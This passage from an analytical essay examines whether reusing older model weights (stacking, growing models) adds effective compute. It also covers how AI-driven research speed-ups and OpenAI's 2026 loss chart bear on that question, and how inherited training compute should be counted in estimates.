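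Under the refitted law, a fivefold budget would go to about 2.3 times the parameters and 2.2 times the tokens. Researchers have tested stacking at that growth factor, and at 20 tokens per parameter the stacked models were still ahead of models trained from scratch. But developers often train on hundreds of tokens per parameter, well past the 50 or so at which the advantage of stacking disappeared in those runs. If that result holds at larger scale, α would be close to zero for many of the models people use. It can't usefully fall below zero, because a developer who expects reuse to do harm can train a new model instead.

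Repeated reuse is also much less studied than a single round. InfiX-V1 grew four times, but within one pretraining run. If long training makes a model harder to improve, that problem could worsen as compute accumulates across a chain of models over several years.

### When better models speed up research

Barnett's main caveat is that algorithmic progress may depend on the models themselves. If reuse produces a better model, and that model helps researchers find new methods, the total benefit could exceed the compute multiplier. In 2023 his only examples were limited tools such as GitHub Copilot, so he left the size of this effect open.

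AI now plays a much larger part in research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI has sped up work at the company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration to AI. He argues that the share is below 50% after accounting for growth in the compute available for experiments.

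Faster research also makes old checkpoints go out of date sooner, which works against reuse. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains per year. With g = 10 and r = 5, the ceiling on the multiplier is 50/49, or about 1.02. The feedback could still matter a lot for AI progress, but inherited compute would contribute very little to it.

### The 2026 loss record

An effect of reuse might show up in the losses that OpenAI published in November 2026. Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives approximate values of 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was little better than GPT-4 after almost three years, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, date the sharp acceleration to February 2026.

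Neither Pachocki's introduction to the data nor the summary of METR's analysis attributes any of this to reuse. The chart can't show whether reuse played a part, because it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see it with training compute on the horizontal axis, but detecting reuse would also require knowing which models started from older weights.

A rough calculation suggests that recycling alone couldn't explain the drop. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, multiplying compute by 1.25 lowers the reducible loss by about 4%. Even if all of GPT-4's loss of 0.91 were reducible, the reduction would be about 0.036, less than a quarter of the 0.15 gap between GPT-4 and the unnamed model. The law's exponent comes from different data, so this only indicates the approximate size of the effect.

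*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives a more ordinary explanation. It suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused compute available. The post presents this as the default hypothesis, not an established fact. If it is right, the new models' lower loss comes mainly from new recipes and larger runs, both of which make older checkpoints less valuable.

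Some of the change could also come from how it was measured. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI switched to a different vocabulary with GPT-4o, that the chart may not correct for this, and that the held-out dataset is small. He still thinks the acceleration is probably real. Kaplan has since published Anthropic's loss curve, which also declines over time.

Developers can also reuse a base model by improving the training that follows, and base-model loss doesn't measure that improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, studied 19 open reasoning models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed base-model loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall. Developers can therefore keep improving products built on the same base model without lowering its loss, and Barnett's adjusted compute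 would show no progress if calculated from loss.

### Counting inherited compute

Reuse also makes "training compute" ambiguous. By the 6ND rule, the second stage of training for the 70B version of Apertus 1.5 took 8.4 × 10²³ operations, while both stages together took 7.1 × 10²⁴, over eight times as much. The smaller number measures the update's compute, and the larger one is a better indication of how capable the model should be. An estimate should list new and inherited compute separately and name the base model. From-scratch equivalent compute, a third quantity, depends on a fitted law, so it shouldn't replace either of the other two.

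The compute total for a grown model has to use the model's size at each stage of training. The invented 7-billion-parameter model took 1.68 × 10²² operations. Using its final size for all 1.15 trillion tokens would give 4.8 × 10²², nearly three times the actual amount. An estimate of the compute used by a whole company or industry should count each base model only once. If a developer trains 16 specialists from one general model, adding up the full totals for all 16 would count the general model's training 16 times.

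Barnett's formula takes new compute as its input. If the totals for recent models already include inherited compute, applying the multiplier counts that compute twice. A series that switches from new to total compute partway through would also show a false jump in growth. It is unclear from Epoch AI's headline rate of 5 times a year how inherited compute is counted, so a forecaster should check the entries for individual models before using the rate in the formula. With perfect reuse and steady 5-fold growth, total compute would be 25% higher than new compute, but both would grow at the same rate.
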